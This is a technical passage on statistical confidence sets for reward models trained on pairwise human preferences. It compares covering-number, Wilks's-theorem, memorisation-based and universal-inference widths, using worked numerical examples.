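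Richer feedback reduces the number of judgements needed but not the number of bits. An annotator who ranks nine responses chooses among 362,880 orders, so each ranking provides at most 18.5 bits. In a ranking version of the Bradley–Terry model, a constant reward gives each order the same probability. The 8-billion-weight model would then need about 7 billion rankings.

### Sizes of real preference datasets

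The preference dataset for Skywork-Reward-V2 is large but falls far short of these requirements. The table gives the largest 16-bit model that could satisfy n > Pb at each stage of that project, and the shortfall for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Data | Comparisons | Largest 16-bit model | Bits per comparison in an 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 290,000 | 18,000 weights | 440,000 |
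| First stage of curation, and the running example | 1 million | 62,500 weights | 128,000 |
| Final Skywork-Reward-V2 training set | 26 million | 1.6 million weights | 4,900 |
| Hypothetical dataset that meets the condition | 128 billion | 8 billion weights | 1 |

With all 26 million pairs, the calculated width is about 3,400 nats per comparison, so the confidence set again contains the whole class for any r_max considered here. Even a model with one bit per weight would have about 300 times too many bits.

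The 26 million pairs may also be worth less than 26 million independent human judgements, because the developers curated the pairs. Filtering pairs by their labels can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption behind the coverage proof.

The preliminary model did well on its developers' benchmarks despite having 440,000 bits for every comparison. The developers started from a pretrained language model, whereas the count treats every setting of the weights as equally available before the first comparison.

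## The scale at which a norm-based cover is taken

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, distinguish parameter-counting bounds, which scale with the number of weights times a logarithm of their size, from norm-based bounds, which scale with the size of the weight matrices times a logarithm of their dimensions. A network with billions of small weights can therefore still have a modest norm-based bound.

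Norm-based bounds depend on the scale in a different way. Trauger and Tewari approximate a weight matrix by an average of k matrices that each have a single nonzero entry. The error falls like 1/√k, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² entries. The entropy then has the form

H(ε) = A/ε²,

where A collects the norms and the logarithms. If a cover of the rewards at scale η has A₀/η² as the logarithm of its size, then A = 4A₀, because brackets of width ε need η = ε/2.

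### From the customary scale to the best one

Zhan and colleagues take brackets at scale 1/n, where this entropy is A·n². If A is at least 1, the entropy exceeds n for any n above 1. The slack per comparison is A·n, which grows with n. For a million comparisons, this width is smaller than the 89 billion nats from 16-bit storage in the running example only if A is below 0.09.

The coverage proof works at any scale, so we can choose ε to minimise

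A/ε² + nε.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ε = (2A/n)^(1/3). The two terms are then 0.63 and 1.26 times A^(1/3)·n^(2/3), and the width is

ζ ≈ 1.89 · A^(1/3) · n^(2/3) + log(1/δ).

The slack per comparison now shrinks as n grows. To exclude the constant reward, ζ must be below n ln 2, which requires A < 0.049n. Replacing nε with n log(1 + ε), which the proof also allows, raises the limit on A to about 0.08n.

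Both limits assume that r̂ fits the comparisons almost perfectly. If the average training loss is instead the 0.55 nats used earlier, A must be below about 0.0004n. For a million comparisons, this lowers the largest allowed A from 49,000 to about 430.

Chaining, which uses many scales, improves the growth rate. The critical distance now satisfies

ρ² = √(A/n) · log(1/ρ) / c,

and the width nρ² is of order √(A·n), up to the logarithm. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the constant for Hellinger brackets is no larger than A, so the same A is a safe choice here.

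The table gives the widths we calculated, in nats, for A = 1,000. In the column for many scales, we set the unknown constant c to 1, so that column shows how the width grows, but its values are not proven.

| Comparisons | Scale 1/n | Best single scale | Many scales, c = 1 | Constant-reward test, n ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 8 × 10¹³ | 83,000 | 22,000 | 201,000 |
| 1 million | 10¹⁵ | 189,000 | 48,000 | 693,000 |
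| 26 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 million | 348,000 | 18 million |

Using many scales helps most when A is far below n. Per comparison, the slack is of order (A/n)^(1/3) with the best single scale and √(A/n) with many scales. Both are of order 1 when A is close to n, so a class with A well above n fails the constant-reward test with either method.

### When weight norms beat a count of the weights

For P weights of 16 bits each, the storage count gives a width of 11.1P nats, whatever the number of comparisons. The best single scale gives a smaller width when

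A < 202 · P³/n².

This comparison matters only if at least one of the two widths passes the constant-reward test. The width based on the storage count passes when P is below n/16. For models above that size, only the norm-based width can pass, and it does when A is below 0.049n. For smaller models both may pass, and the inequality determines which is narrower.

| Comparisons | Largest A that passes | Norms win at P = 4,096 if | Norms win at P = 1 million if |
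|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 14,000 | A < 165 | A passes the test |
| 1 million | 49,000 | A < 14 | A passes the test |
| 26 million | 1.3 million | A < 0.02 | A < 299,000 |

As n grows, the width based on the parameter count P stays fixed while the norm-based width grows like n^(2/3), so the count gives the better bound once there is enough data. With covers at many scales instead of one, the two widths are equal when A is of order P²/n, up to constants and logarithms. This widens the range of A over which the norm-based width is smaller whenever P is below n. In the running example, P is 8,000 times n, so only norms could give a useful width.

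The linear head shows how demanding the condition is. If the features have length at most 1 and the absolute values of the 4,096 weights add up to at most 5, the covering lemma of Trauger and Tewari gives A₀ = 25 · log(8,193), or about 225, so A is about 900. With a million comparisons, the best single scale gives a width of about 183,000 nats. The storage count gives 45,000, and the bracket bound for a linear head gives 39,000 even though it allows a larger set of weights.

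### How fast the error falls

The widths translate into squared Hellinger errors of the following orders:

- (A/n)^(1/3) for a norm-based cover at the best single scale
- (A/n)^(1/2), times a logarithm, for a norm-based cover at many scales
- P/n, times a logarithm, for a count of the weights.

Halving the error therefore takes about eight, four or two times as many comparisons. For the single scale, the constants in the bracket proof bound the squared error by 11.3 · (A/n)^(1/3). A constant prediction of 1/2 already keeps the root-mean-square error in the win probability at or below 0.5. With a million comparisons, the bound guarantees a smaller error only if A is below about 11.

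The policy-bound test is stricter, requiring about 40 million comparisons for each unit of A at r_max = 5 and C = 1. If for some pair the class contains one reward that scores a above b by 5 and another that scores b above a by 5, no bracket narrower than about 1.97 contains both, so A must be at least 2.7. The single-scale width for such a class therefore needs at least about 107 million comparisons to pass the test.

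The middle rate is close to the best possible. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*, study how to predict the distribution of an outcome, such as a preference, from an input. They measure entropy in Hellinger distance on the observed inputs. They prove that if this entropy is of order A/ε², every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order √(A/n) for large n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also construct an estimator that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when A is at most of order √n.

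The lower bound eventually stops applying to a network with P weights, because the network's entropy at very fine scales grows only like P log(1/ε). The faster rate P/n applies once n exceeds roughly P²/A, which is about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons for 8 billion weights and A = 1,000.

### A claimed rate of 1/n

In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report bounds of order 1/n on the excess risk of transformers, including when the weight norms are limited. Excess risk is the expected loss of the fitted model minus the lowest achievable loss. For preferences under realizability, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true preferences to the fitted ones.

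Their corollary for several layers has a familiar form. Apart from an approximation term that vanishes under realizability, the excess risk is at most

(4KS/n) · (1 + log N(ε)) + 8Kε,

where K is a Lipschitz constant of the loss and S adds the bounds on the true function and on the final readout weights. As in the bracket proof, one term pays for the size of the cover and the other for its coarseness. The rate therefore depends on how log N(ε) grows as ε shrinks.

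To apply the corollary, Li and colleagues cover each weight matrix separately and choose the scales that minimise the sum of the log covering numbers. Each log covering number is proportional to 1/ε², and so is the minimum sum, which we write as G/ε². Although this sum is already a logarithm, their norm-based theorem uses log(G/ε²), which takes the logarithm a second time. With G = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 10 million nats, but the theorem uses about 16.

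With the extra logarithm, choosing ε = 1/n gives an error of order (log n)/n. Without it, the best choice is ε = (SG/n)^(1/3), and the bound becomes

12K · (SG/n)^(1/3) + 4KS/n.

Their corollary thus implies a rate of n^(−1/3), the same as for a likelihood set at a single scale. Trauger and Tewari obtain a faster rate from the same kind of entropy, 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, by using many scales. For logarithmic loss, the lower bound of Bilodeau and colleagues also rules out a rate of 1/n as long as the entropy actually grows like 1/ε².

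Li and colleagues also prove a theorem for matrices of limited rank, in which the entropy grows only like log(1/ε). That form gives a rate of (log n)/n, but the multiplier on the logarithm looks too small. It is a sum of ranks, up to constants, whereas a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank 16 has about 131,000 free parameters. A cover at fine scales must account for all of them, so the rate is the parametric one with a smaller P.

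### Covers that hold only on the sample

Trauger and Tewari quote a sample-based cover from a 2022 paper by Edelman and co-workers. The entropy of that cover contains the logarithm of the number of inputs. Trauger and Tewari's own lemma, for matrices with a bounded sum of absolute entries, has no such term. They prove it by covering the weights themselves, so the cover holds for every input of bounded length. If each layer also projects its hidden states onto a ball of fixed radius, these covers combine into a uniform cover of the whole network, which we can use in H(ε).

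When the comparisons are independent, a cover that holds only on the sample is enough to guarantee the confidence set's coverage, although the published proofs don't use this fact. Once we fix the observed responses, the annotators' answers remain random and independent, and the expected likelihood ratio is still 1. The list of brackets can therefore depend on the responses, as long as it does not depend on the answers. This argument fails when a learner chooses pairs based on earlier answers, because the pairs then carry information about those answers.

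A reward that is nearly right on the observed pairs could still be wrong on new ones, so accuracy needs a further argument. The usual one is symmetrization, which uses the imaginary second sample mentioned earlier. Swapping a comparison with its counterpart in that sample leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the proof can attach a random sign to each difference. With both samples fixed, only the rewards' values on those samples matter. The resulting measure of class size is the Rademacher complexity, which is the average, over random signs, of the best correlation that a function in the class achieves with those signs.

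Bilodeau and colleagues use a refined version. They build a cover from the inputs in one half of the data and use the other half to weight its members. Their estimator is a weighted average of models, so their theorem does not give a width for a likelihood set. They also describe natural settings where maximum likelihood has a worse error rate than their estimator.

Work on preference learning contains much of the required mathematics. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the excess risk of a Bradley–Terry fit through the Rademacher complexity of score differences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) obtains a complexity of W/√m for a linear class, where W bounds the weights and m is the sample size. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the number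 of weights to bound the largest gap between average and expected log-likelihood over a class of feed-forward networks.

These results concern the fitted reward. The likelihood sets for preferences described earlier use uniform covers or a finite number of rewards, and the step that would join the two lines of work appears to be missing from the literature. It is short. Let D(r) be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true preferences to those under r, and let Z be the largest amount, over all r in R, by which the average log-likelihood ratio of r to r* exceeds its expected value, −D(r). Then every reward satisfies

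L(r) − L(r*) ≤ n · [Z − D(r)].

Suppose we use symmetrization to prove that nZ ≤ ζ with probability 1 − δ. When this bound holds, no reward has a log-likelihood more than ζ above that of r*, because D(r) is never negative. So r* lies in C(ζ). Any other member of the set has a log-likelihood at most ζ below that of r*, so its divergence D(r) is at most 2ζ/n. Coverage and accuracy therefore both follow from the bound on Z, and a cover that holds only on the sample is enough to prove that bound.

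For linear rewards the constants are explicit. If B and R bound the lengths of the weight and feature vectors and r_max = 2BR, the standard Rademacher bound and McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far Z strays from its mean, give

ζ = r_max · √n · [2 + √(2 log(1/δ))].

The formula for the norm-based width does not include the number of features. With r_max = 10, a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, this width is about 44,500 nats, compared with 39,000 from brackets for a head with 4,096 weights. The norm-based width is the smaller one when there are fewer than about 700,000 comparisons.

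The accuracy guarantee improves more than the width does. Pinsker's inequality bounds the root-mean-square error in the win probability by √(ζ/n), which is 0.21, compared with 0.48 from the bracket proof. At r_max = 5 and C = 1, passing the policy-bound test takes about 1.8 million comparisons instead of 8 million.

For a transformer, the entropy integral bounds the Rademacher complexity by order √(A/n), up to a logarithm, and the same argument gives a width of order √(A·n). This argument is less useful for bounds that count the weights. The bound of Luo and colleagues would give a width of at least order √(n·P), which is larger than the bracket width of order P log n when n is much larger than P.

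Their simulations also suggest that P predicts the error poorly. They trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million weights on 16,384 comparisons, with 50 repetitions for each size. The loss in reward from acting on the fitted model fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a broad range of sizes gave losses close to the minimum.

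## Whether the large width is an artefact of the proof

The widths calculated so far are upper bounds, and a better proof might justify a smaller one. But there is a limit to how much better a proof can do. The confidence set C(ζ) contains r* exactly when ζ is at least

G = L(r̂) − L(r*),

the number of nats by which the best fit beats the true reward on the observed comparisons. A set that must contain r* with probability 95 percent therefore needs a fixed width of at least the 95th percentile of G, whatever the proof technique.

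### Few weights and many comparisons

Wilks's theorem gives the distribution of G when the number of weights P stays fixed and n grows. Consider a reward with a single weight w. Near its maximum ŵ, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola,

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) − ½ · n · I · (w − ŵ)²,

where I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison reveals about w. In large samples the error of ŵ is approximately normal with variance 1/(nI). Substituting the true weight for w shows that G is half the square of a standard normal variable. Its 95th percentile is 1.92 nats.

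With P weights, G is half the sum of P such squares, so 2G has a chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom. G therefore has mean P/2 and standard deviation √(P/2). Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, list the conditions for this result: P is fixed, the covariates (here, differences between feature vectors) vary in all P directions, and the maximum-likelihood estimate exists and is unique.

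The running example's linear head has P = 4,096 weights, and the 95th percentile of G is about 2,120 nats, or 0.52 per weight. The bracket proof at its best scale gives 39,000 nats, or 9.5 per weight. So a width proportional to the number of weights is unavoidable, but the extra logarithmic factor comes from the proof.

That logarithm affects the policy guarantee. If the log-likelihood is close to a parabola, the mean squared difference between any two rewards in the set is at most 8κζ/n. The table shows how many comparisons are needed to pass the policy-bound test at C = 1, both under this approximation and under the bracket proof.

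| r_max | Bracket proof | Width from Wilks's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 million | 90,000 |
| 5 | 8 million | 100,000 |
| 10 | 420 million | 3.7 million |

The last column is our own large-sample estimate, not a proven guarantee. It suggests that a million comparisons could support a useful statement about a linear head at r_max = 5, which the bracket proof cannot provide.

### When weights are a sizeable fraction of the comparisons

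Wilks's theorem becomes inaccurate when P grows in proportion to n. Sur and colleagues studied logistic regression with normally distributed features and coin-toss labels, so the true weights were all zero. They proved that when P/n approaches a constant below 1/2, the distribution of twice the gain in log-likelihood from a fixed number of extra features approaches a chi-squared distribution multiplied by a factor above 1, which is about 1.5 at P/n = 0.3. In simulations with 4,000 observations and 1,200 features, 11.1 percent of the classical p-values fell below 0.05, compared with 5.0 percent after correcting for this factor.

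The theorem concerns a few features at a time, whereas G depends on all P together. Adding the features one by one gives a rough estimate of the total gap. If the factor rises steadily from 1 to 1.5 as P/n goes from 0 to 0.3, the total gap at P/n = 0.3 should lie between 0.15n and 0.225n nats, compared with the 0.15n that Wilks's theorem predicts.

Once P/n exceeds 1/2, some weight vector almost certainly ranks every training pair in agreement with its label, even though the labels are random. The maximum-likelihood estimate then does not exist, and the log-likelihood can come arbitrarily close to zero. The true reward's log-likelihood is still −n log 2, so the gap is n log 2, or about 0.693n, compared with the 0.25n that Wilks's theorem would predict at P/n = 1/2.

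Real preferences depend on the features, which makes the data easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derive the boundary for this case, and their simulations with 4,000 observations match it closely. Their version without an intercept suits pairwise comparisons, since swapping the two responses should reverse the prediction. We solved their formula numerically. The boundary falls from 0.5 to about 0.44 when true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.345 when it is 2. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from normal features to the wider family of elliptical distributions. Hidden states need not belong to that family either, so these values are only a guide for reward models.

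A linear head with 4,096 weights and a million comparisons has P/n = 0.004, far below the boundary for any realistic rewards. For the same head, the estimate stops existing below 8,192 comparisons if the labels are random, below about 9,300 at a standard deviation of 1, and below about 11,900 at 2. Jia's experiments used 9,600 comparisons, so they would be close to this boundary if the head had 4,096 weights. Bounding the rewards keeps the estimate finite, but the best fit can still follow the noise.

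### Classes that can fit any labels

Now suppose the class is flexible enough to rank every training pair in whichever order the annotator chose. With r_max = 10, the best fit can then have a loss as low as 0.000045 nats per comparison. If every comparison has a true probability of 0.75, the true reward has an average loss of

−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562 nats.

The set must therefore have a width of about 0.56n, which is 562,000 nats for a million comparisons. Random variation adds only about 800 nats at the 95 percent level. Our calculation uses no covering number, union bound or unspecified constant.

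The required width grows with label noise. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons a reward must fit perfectly to belong to the set if it gives both responses equal scores in all the others.

| True probability of the better response | Width needed for a million comparisons | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 673,000 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 562,000 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 325,000 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 56,000 | 92% |

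The set also contains every reward that fits the whole sample, whatever its values on other pairs. One such reward could agree with the annotators on the million training pairs and reverse r* on all others. When prompts and responses rarely repeat, this reward is wrong about almost every new pair. It fits the data better than r* does, so no accuracy bound can exclude it.

A width of 562,000 nats passes the constant-reward test, since the constant reward falls 693,000 nats short of a perfect fit, but this does not help the pessimistic planner. Suppose the class can assign arbitrary scores to unseen responses. Then for any policy that produces only unseen responses, some reward in the set gives zero to all of them and r_max to any unseen response from the reference policy. If the reference policy rarely repeats a training response, the worst-case gain is close to −r_max, and the planner returns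 the reference policy.

Suppose each prompt has two responses, the class can choose the reward difference for each prompt freely, and annotators compare each pair k times. With a true probability of 0.75, the expected gap per prompt is 0.56 nats for k = 1, 0.60 for k = 2 and 0.61 for k = 4, and it approaches 0.50, the limit given by Wilks's theorem, as k grows. The needed width is therefore slightly more than half a nat for each reward difference that the class can set independently. Because n comparisons can involve at most n such differences, the gap stops growing once the class can set all of them independently.

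In the running example, the trivial width of n log 2, or 693,000 nats, can replace the 89 billion nats from 16-bit storage. But if the model can fit any labels and the true probability is 0.75, a better proof could reduce the width to no less than about 562,000 nats.

### Do reward models reach this regime?

Parameter counts alone cannot show that training finds a perfect fit. Experiments with several epochs, or passes through the data, give more direct evidence.

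Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs). They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained 22.5 million weights in total, nearly 500 for each comparison in a PRISM training set. The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch. They continued five runs for ten epochs and concluded from the loss curves that the model had memorised all the samples.

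Accuracy on held-out users, by contrast, was highest after one epoch, at 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community Alignment, and fell to 63 and 69 percent after three. One would expect this drop if later epochs mostly fit noise. But the evidence for complete memorisation is indirect, because Verhoeven and colleagues added a margin and a regularisation term to the loss and did not test whether the model could also fit randomly reassigned labels.

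They also measured how much the model memorised each pair. They trained on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair present in 20 and absent from 5, and compared the model's probability for the annotator's choice when the pair was present and when it was absent. After three epochs, this probability was high either way for most pairs, and large differences were rare. It depended more on whether the pair was in the training data for pairs that broke a simple pattern, such as those in which the annotator preferred the shorter response. A three-billion-parameter model memorised slightly more than the smaller one and did little better on unseen pairs.

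Developers of larger models report similar problems. *Command A* (2025) describes "high memorisation" in reward models and says performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. Its developers therefore trained the model in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on 350,000 better ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model did worse when trained for longer than one epoch, and *RLBFF* (2025) limits such models to one epoch because they are known to overfit after that.

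Other results are less negative. In the experiments for *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight of the eighteen best reward models had trained for two epochs, and training reward models for extra epochs did not inherently harm the chatbots trained with those models. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that a chatbot trained with DPO, whose objective has the same logistic form as reward-model training, ranked its training pairs perfectly after one epoch, yet three epochs produced the strongest version. A model can therefore fit its sample almost perfectly and still be useful, although a likelihood set that contains it also contains any useless model with the same fit.

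Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the harm to pairs that annotators rarely compare. In their example, options 1 and 2 are compared a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Full optimisation on that single comparison pushes the estimated difference between options 1 and 3 to infinity, and with probability 0.27 in the wrong direction. A likelihood set a few nats wide handles this case well, because the comparison lowers the log-likelihood of the true reward by at most 1.3 nats relative to the best fit, so the set includes rewards that favour either option. With a large network, however, nearly every comparison may be of this kind, and these small differences in log-likelihood then add up to 0.56n.

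### Redundant weights and singular models

Most of the 8 billion weights may be redundant, in which case P/2 would greatly overstate the effective size of the class. Wilks's theorem does not apply to a network with redundant weights, because many weight settings give the same function and cannot be distinguished from data. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) therefore classes neural networks as singular models, which the classical theory does not cover.

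Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces P/2 with a learning coefficient λ. As *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains, the volume of weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ. In a regular model, the weights can move about √ε in each of the P directions before the loss rises by ε, so the volume shrinks like ε^(P/2) and λ = P/2. If the data don't constrain some directions, λ is smaller.

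Researchers estimate λ near a trained model by sampling. The method in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) draws weights from a distribution that favours a low loss and closeness to the trained weights w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss of the samples − loss at w*],

where β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. If the loss is a parabola in all P directions and the pull towards w* is weak, the average rise is P/(2nβ), and the formula returns P/2.

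A small λ does not justify a small ζ, though. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), λ appears in Watanabe's expansion of the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the weights. The gap G instead depends on the single best setting of the weights. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, and each reward in the class is a weight a times one of a million unrelated features. The loss is near its minimum whenever a is near zero, so λ = 1/2, the same as for a single known feature. But the best fit uses whichever feature happens to match the noise best. By our calculation, the median of G is then about 12 nats, compared with 0.23 for one known feature. The difference between an average and a maximum could be far larger in a transformer.

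### Training does not search the whole class

The interpolation argument concerns the best fit in the class, and developers usually stop training long before reaching it. A pretrained model fine-tuned for one epoch may fit the sample no better than r* does. The gap in fit between the trained model and r* could therefore be small or negative even when G is 562,000 nats.

Centring the set on the trained model does not exploit this. Any likelihood set has the form

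{ r in R : L(r) ≥ t }

for some level t. To contain r*, the level must be no higher than L(r*). Every reward that fits the sample better than r* is then also in the set, including all those that memorise it, whether or not training would ever find them. The choice of centre affects only how one calculates t.

An upper limit on the likelihood would exclude rewards that fit the sample suspiciously well. It would still admit the reward in the earlier table that memorises 19 percent of the comparisons and treats the rest as ties, because that reward fits the sample exactly as well as r* does.

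Using the limits of training would require replacing R with the smaller class of functions that training can produce, and assuming that r* belongs to it. There are at most 2ⁿ such functions, because the n labels determine the trained model once the pairs, their order and the random seed are fixed. The finite-class width is then n log 2 + log(1/δ), the same as the trivial width that holds for any class. A useful bound would require showing that most changes to the labels barely change the trained model's predictions, so that far fewer than 2ⁿ of the possible models are noticeably different.

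## Thresholds that do not depend on the size of the class

A likelihood set whose threshold is measured from the log-likelihood of r̂ has to be wide because r̂ was fitted to the same comparisons that define the set. If the threshold is measured instead from the log-likelihood of a reward chosen without those comparisons, a slack of log(1/δ) is enough for the set to contain r* with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05 this slack is 3.0 nats, whether the reward model has 4,096 weights or 8 billion.

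### Splitting the data

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, construct such a set by splitting the data. Applied to preferences, the method first fits a reward r₁ to one half of the comparisons, by any procedure. Let L₀(r) be the log-likelihood of r on the other half. The confidence set is

{ r in R : L₀(r) ≥ L₀(r₁) − log(1/δ) }.

The proof of coverage has three steps.

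1. Given the first half, r₁ is a fixed reward that the answers in the second half did not influence.
2. The likelihood ratio e^(L₀(r₁) − L₀(r*)) on the second half therefore has expected value 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, this ratio reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise r* is in the set.

The threshold needs no union bound over the class because r* is compared with only one alternative, r₁. This alternative may be an average of several models or a pretrained network fine-tuned for a single epoch, and it need not belong to R. A poor r₁ makes the confidence set larger but does not reduce its coverage.

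Wasserman and colleagues designed the method for irregular models, in which the distribution of the usual likelihood ratio is unknown or intractable. Networks with redundant weights are also irregular, so the method applies to them even though Wilks's theorem does not.

*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses that realizability is still necessary. Wasserman and colleagues prove a partial exception in which the confidence set covers a best approximation to the truth, provided the class of probability models is convex and contains that approximation. The exception does not apply to annotators with conflicting tastes, because a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model.

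### How large the split set is

The 3 nats are not directly comparable with the earlier widths, because the split set starts from the held-out fit of r₁ and not from the best fit. Let r̂₀ be the best fit to the second half. Measured from r̂₀, the split set has the width

L₀(r̂₀) − L₀(r₁) + log(1/δ).

For a linear head in the range where Wilks's theorem holds, the log-likelihood of r̂₀ on the second half is about P/2 nats higher than that of r*, and the log-likelihood of r* is higher than that of r₁ by about the same amount. With 4,096 weights and a million comparisons, the width is therefore about 4,100 nats on the 500,000 comparisons in the second half. Wilks's theorem gives a width of 2,120 nats on the full million.

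Wasserman and colleagues find the same loss when estimating the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions, where the squared radius of their set is about four times that of the classical set. By the same large-sample approximation, passing the policy-bound test at r_max = 5 and C = 1 would take about 390,000 comparisons, compared with 100,000 for the width from Wilks's theorem and 8 million for the bracket proof.

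Cross-fitting makes better use of the data by computing a second likelihood ratio with the roles of the two halves swapped. It then averages the two ratios and keeps every reward for which the average is at most 1/δ. The average also has expected value 1 at r*, so the same proof applies. Averaging over many random splits is also valid and makes the result depend less on any one split.

### Predicting one answer at a time

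A sequential version uses every comparison both for fitting and for testing. Before each answer arrives, the learner predicts it with a reward fitted to the earlier answers only. Let qᵢ be the probability that this reward gave to the answer that annotator i then chose. The set after n comparisons is

{ r in R : L(r) ≥ log q₁ + … + log qₙ − log(1/δ) }.

Each prediction uses only earlier answers, so the martingale argument for adaptive data applies unchanged and gives coverage in all rounds simultaneously. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) traces the construction to work by Robbins in 1970.

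Ordinary training already computes this threshold, although the papers do not discuss this. In the first epoch, the optimiser computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it. If the loss is the plain Bradley–Terry loss and no pair repeats, the total first-epoch loss is −(log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

Suppose the average first-epoch loss is 0.60 nats over a million comparisons. The set then contains every reward whose average loss is at most 0.600003. This excludes a constant reward, whose loss is 0.693. An 8-billion-weight model can therefore pass the constant-reward test with a million comparisons, whereas it would need at least 128 billion comparisons if the width came from 16-bit storage.

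*Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) applies the sequential set to bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy payoff. Early predictions are often poor, and each bad one lowers the threshold. The paper therefore raises each factor of the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with a smaller power where the prediction is expected to be biased. The expected value of each factor is then at most 1, so coverage holds. In the paper's experiments, the resulting learner did better than learners using other sets with proven coverage, and about as well as learners using heuristically tuned sets.

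Measured from r̂, the width of the sequential set is log(1/δ) plus the regret, which is the amount by which r̂ fits the data better than the running predictions did. Any proven bound on the regret of some prediction algorithm therefore gives a valid width around r̂, even if no one runs that algorithm. For logistic regression with d weights, Kirschner and colleagues use a known regret bound to obtain

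ζ = log(1/δ) + 10d · log(e + Sn/(2d)),

where S bounds the length of the weight vector. With d = 4,096, S = 10 and a million comparisons, this is about 291,000 nats, far more than the 39,000 from brackets. The set built from the actual predictions does not need this worst-case bound.

The formula contains S only inside a logarithm, whereas Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiply the whole capacity term by 60(2S + 1). *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) had already removed polynomial factors of S from the radius for two-outcome data. Analyses of RLHF with general reward classes still use the class size. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), for example, the squared radius is 4e · log(NT/δ), where N measures the size of the class and T is the number of rounds.

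### Weighting rewards before seeing the data

Another way to avoid the class size is to decide in advance which rewards deserve the most attention. Give each reward s in a countable class a prior weight μ(s), chosen before the data arrive, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Kirschner and colleagues give the following set for finite classes:

{ r in R : L(r) ≥ M − log(1/δ) }, where M is the maximum of L(s) + log μ(s) over all s.

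Coverage follows from a bound on the sum of the likelihood ratios e^(L(s) − L(r*)), weighted by μ(s). Each ratio has expected value 1, so the weighted sum has expected value at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the sum is below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Each term is then also below 1/δ, so L(r*) > L(s) + log μ(s) − log(1/δ) for all s. Ville's inequality extends this to all rounds.

With equal weights, the penalty is log |R|, as in the union bound. A more useful prior comes from a code that gives each reward a binary description that is not the beginning of any other. If K(s) is the length in bits of the description of s, the weights 2^(−K(s)) add up to at most 1, and the penalty is K(s) · ln 2. In the threshold, the description length of the best penalised fit therefore replaces log |R|, and the description length of r* does not appear.

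For example, suppose some reward has an average loss of 0.60 on a million comparisons, and so fits about 93,000 nats better than the constant reward. The set excludes the constant reward if the better reward can be described in fewer than about 134,000 bits. A linear head with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, provided the code treats the frozen network as known. Describing all 8 billion weights takes 128 billion bits.

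Averaging the likelihood over the prior, instead of taking the largest penalised term, gives a threshold at least as high, so the confidence set is no larger. Kirschner and colleagues show that the sequential threshold equals this one if the learner predicts each answer by averaging over the Bayesian posterior.

Averaging over the prior also makes Watanabe's learning coefficient λ relevant. λ could not justify a small width around r̂, but Watanabe's expansion puts the logarithm of the averaged likelihood about λ log n below the log-likelihood of r*. If the sample is large enough for the expansion to hold, a network with many redundant weights may have a small λ and therefore a threshold close to the log-likelihood of r*.

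Computing the average exactly is impractical for a large network. Kirschner and colleagues replace it with a lower bound that holds for any distribution ρ over rewards:

average of L(r) under ρ − KL(ρ, μ),

where KL(ρ, μ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from the prior. A lower threshold only enlarges the set, so an approximate posterior preserves coverage.

### Capacity returns in the accuracy bound

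Coverage only requires that the likelihood of r* not be much lower than the likelihood of one competitor, or than a weighted average of the competitors' likelihoods. For the confidence set to be accurate, every badly wrong reward must have a lower likelihood than r*, so the number of wrong rewards matters again.

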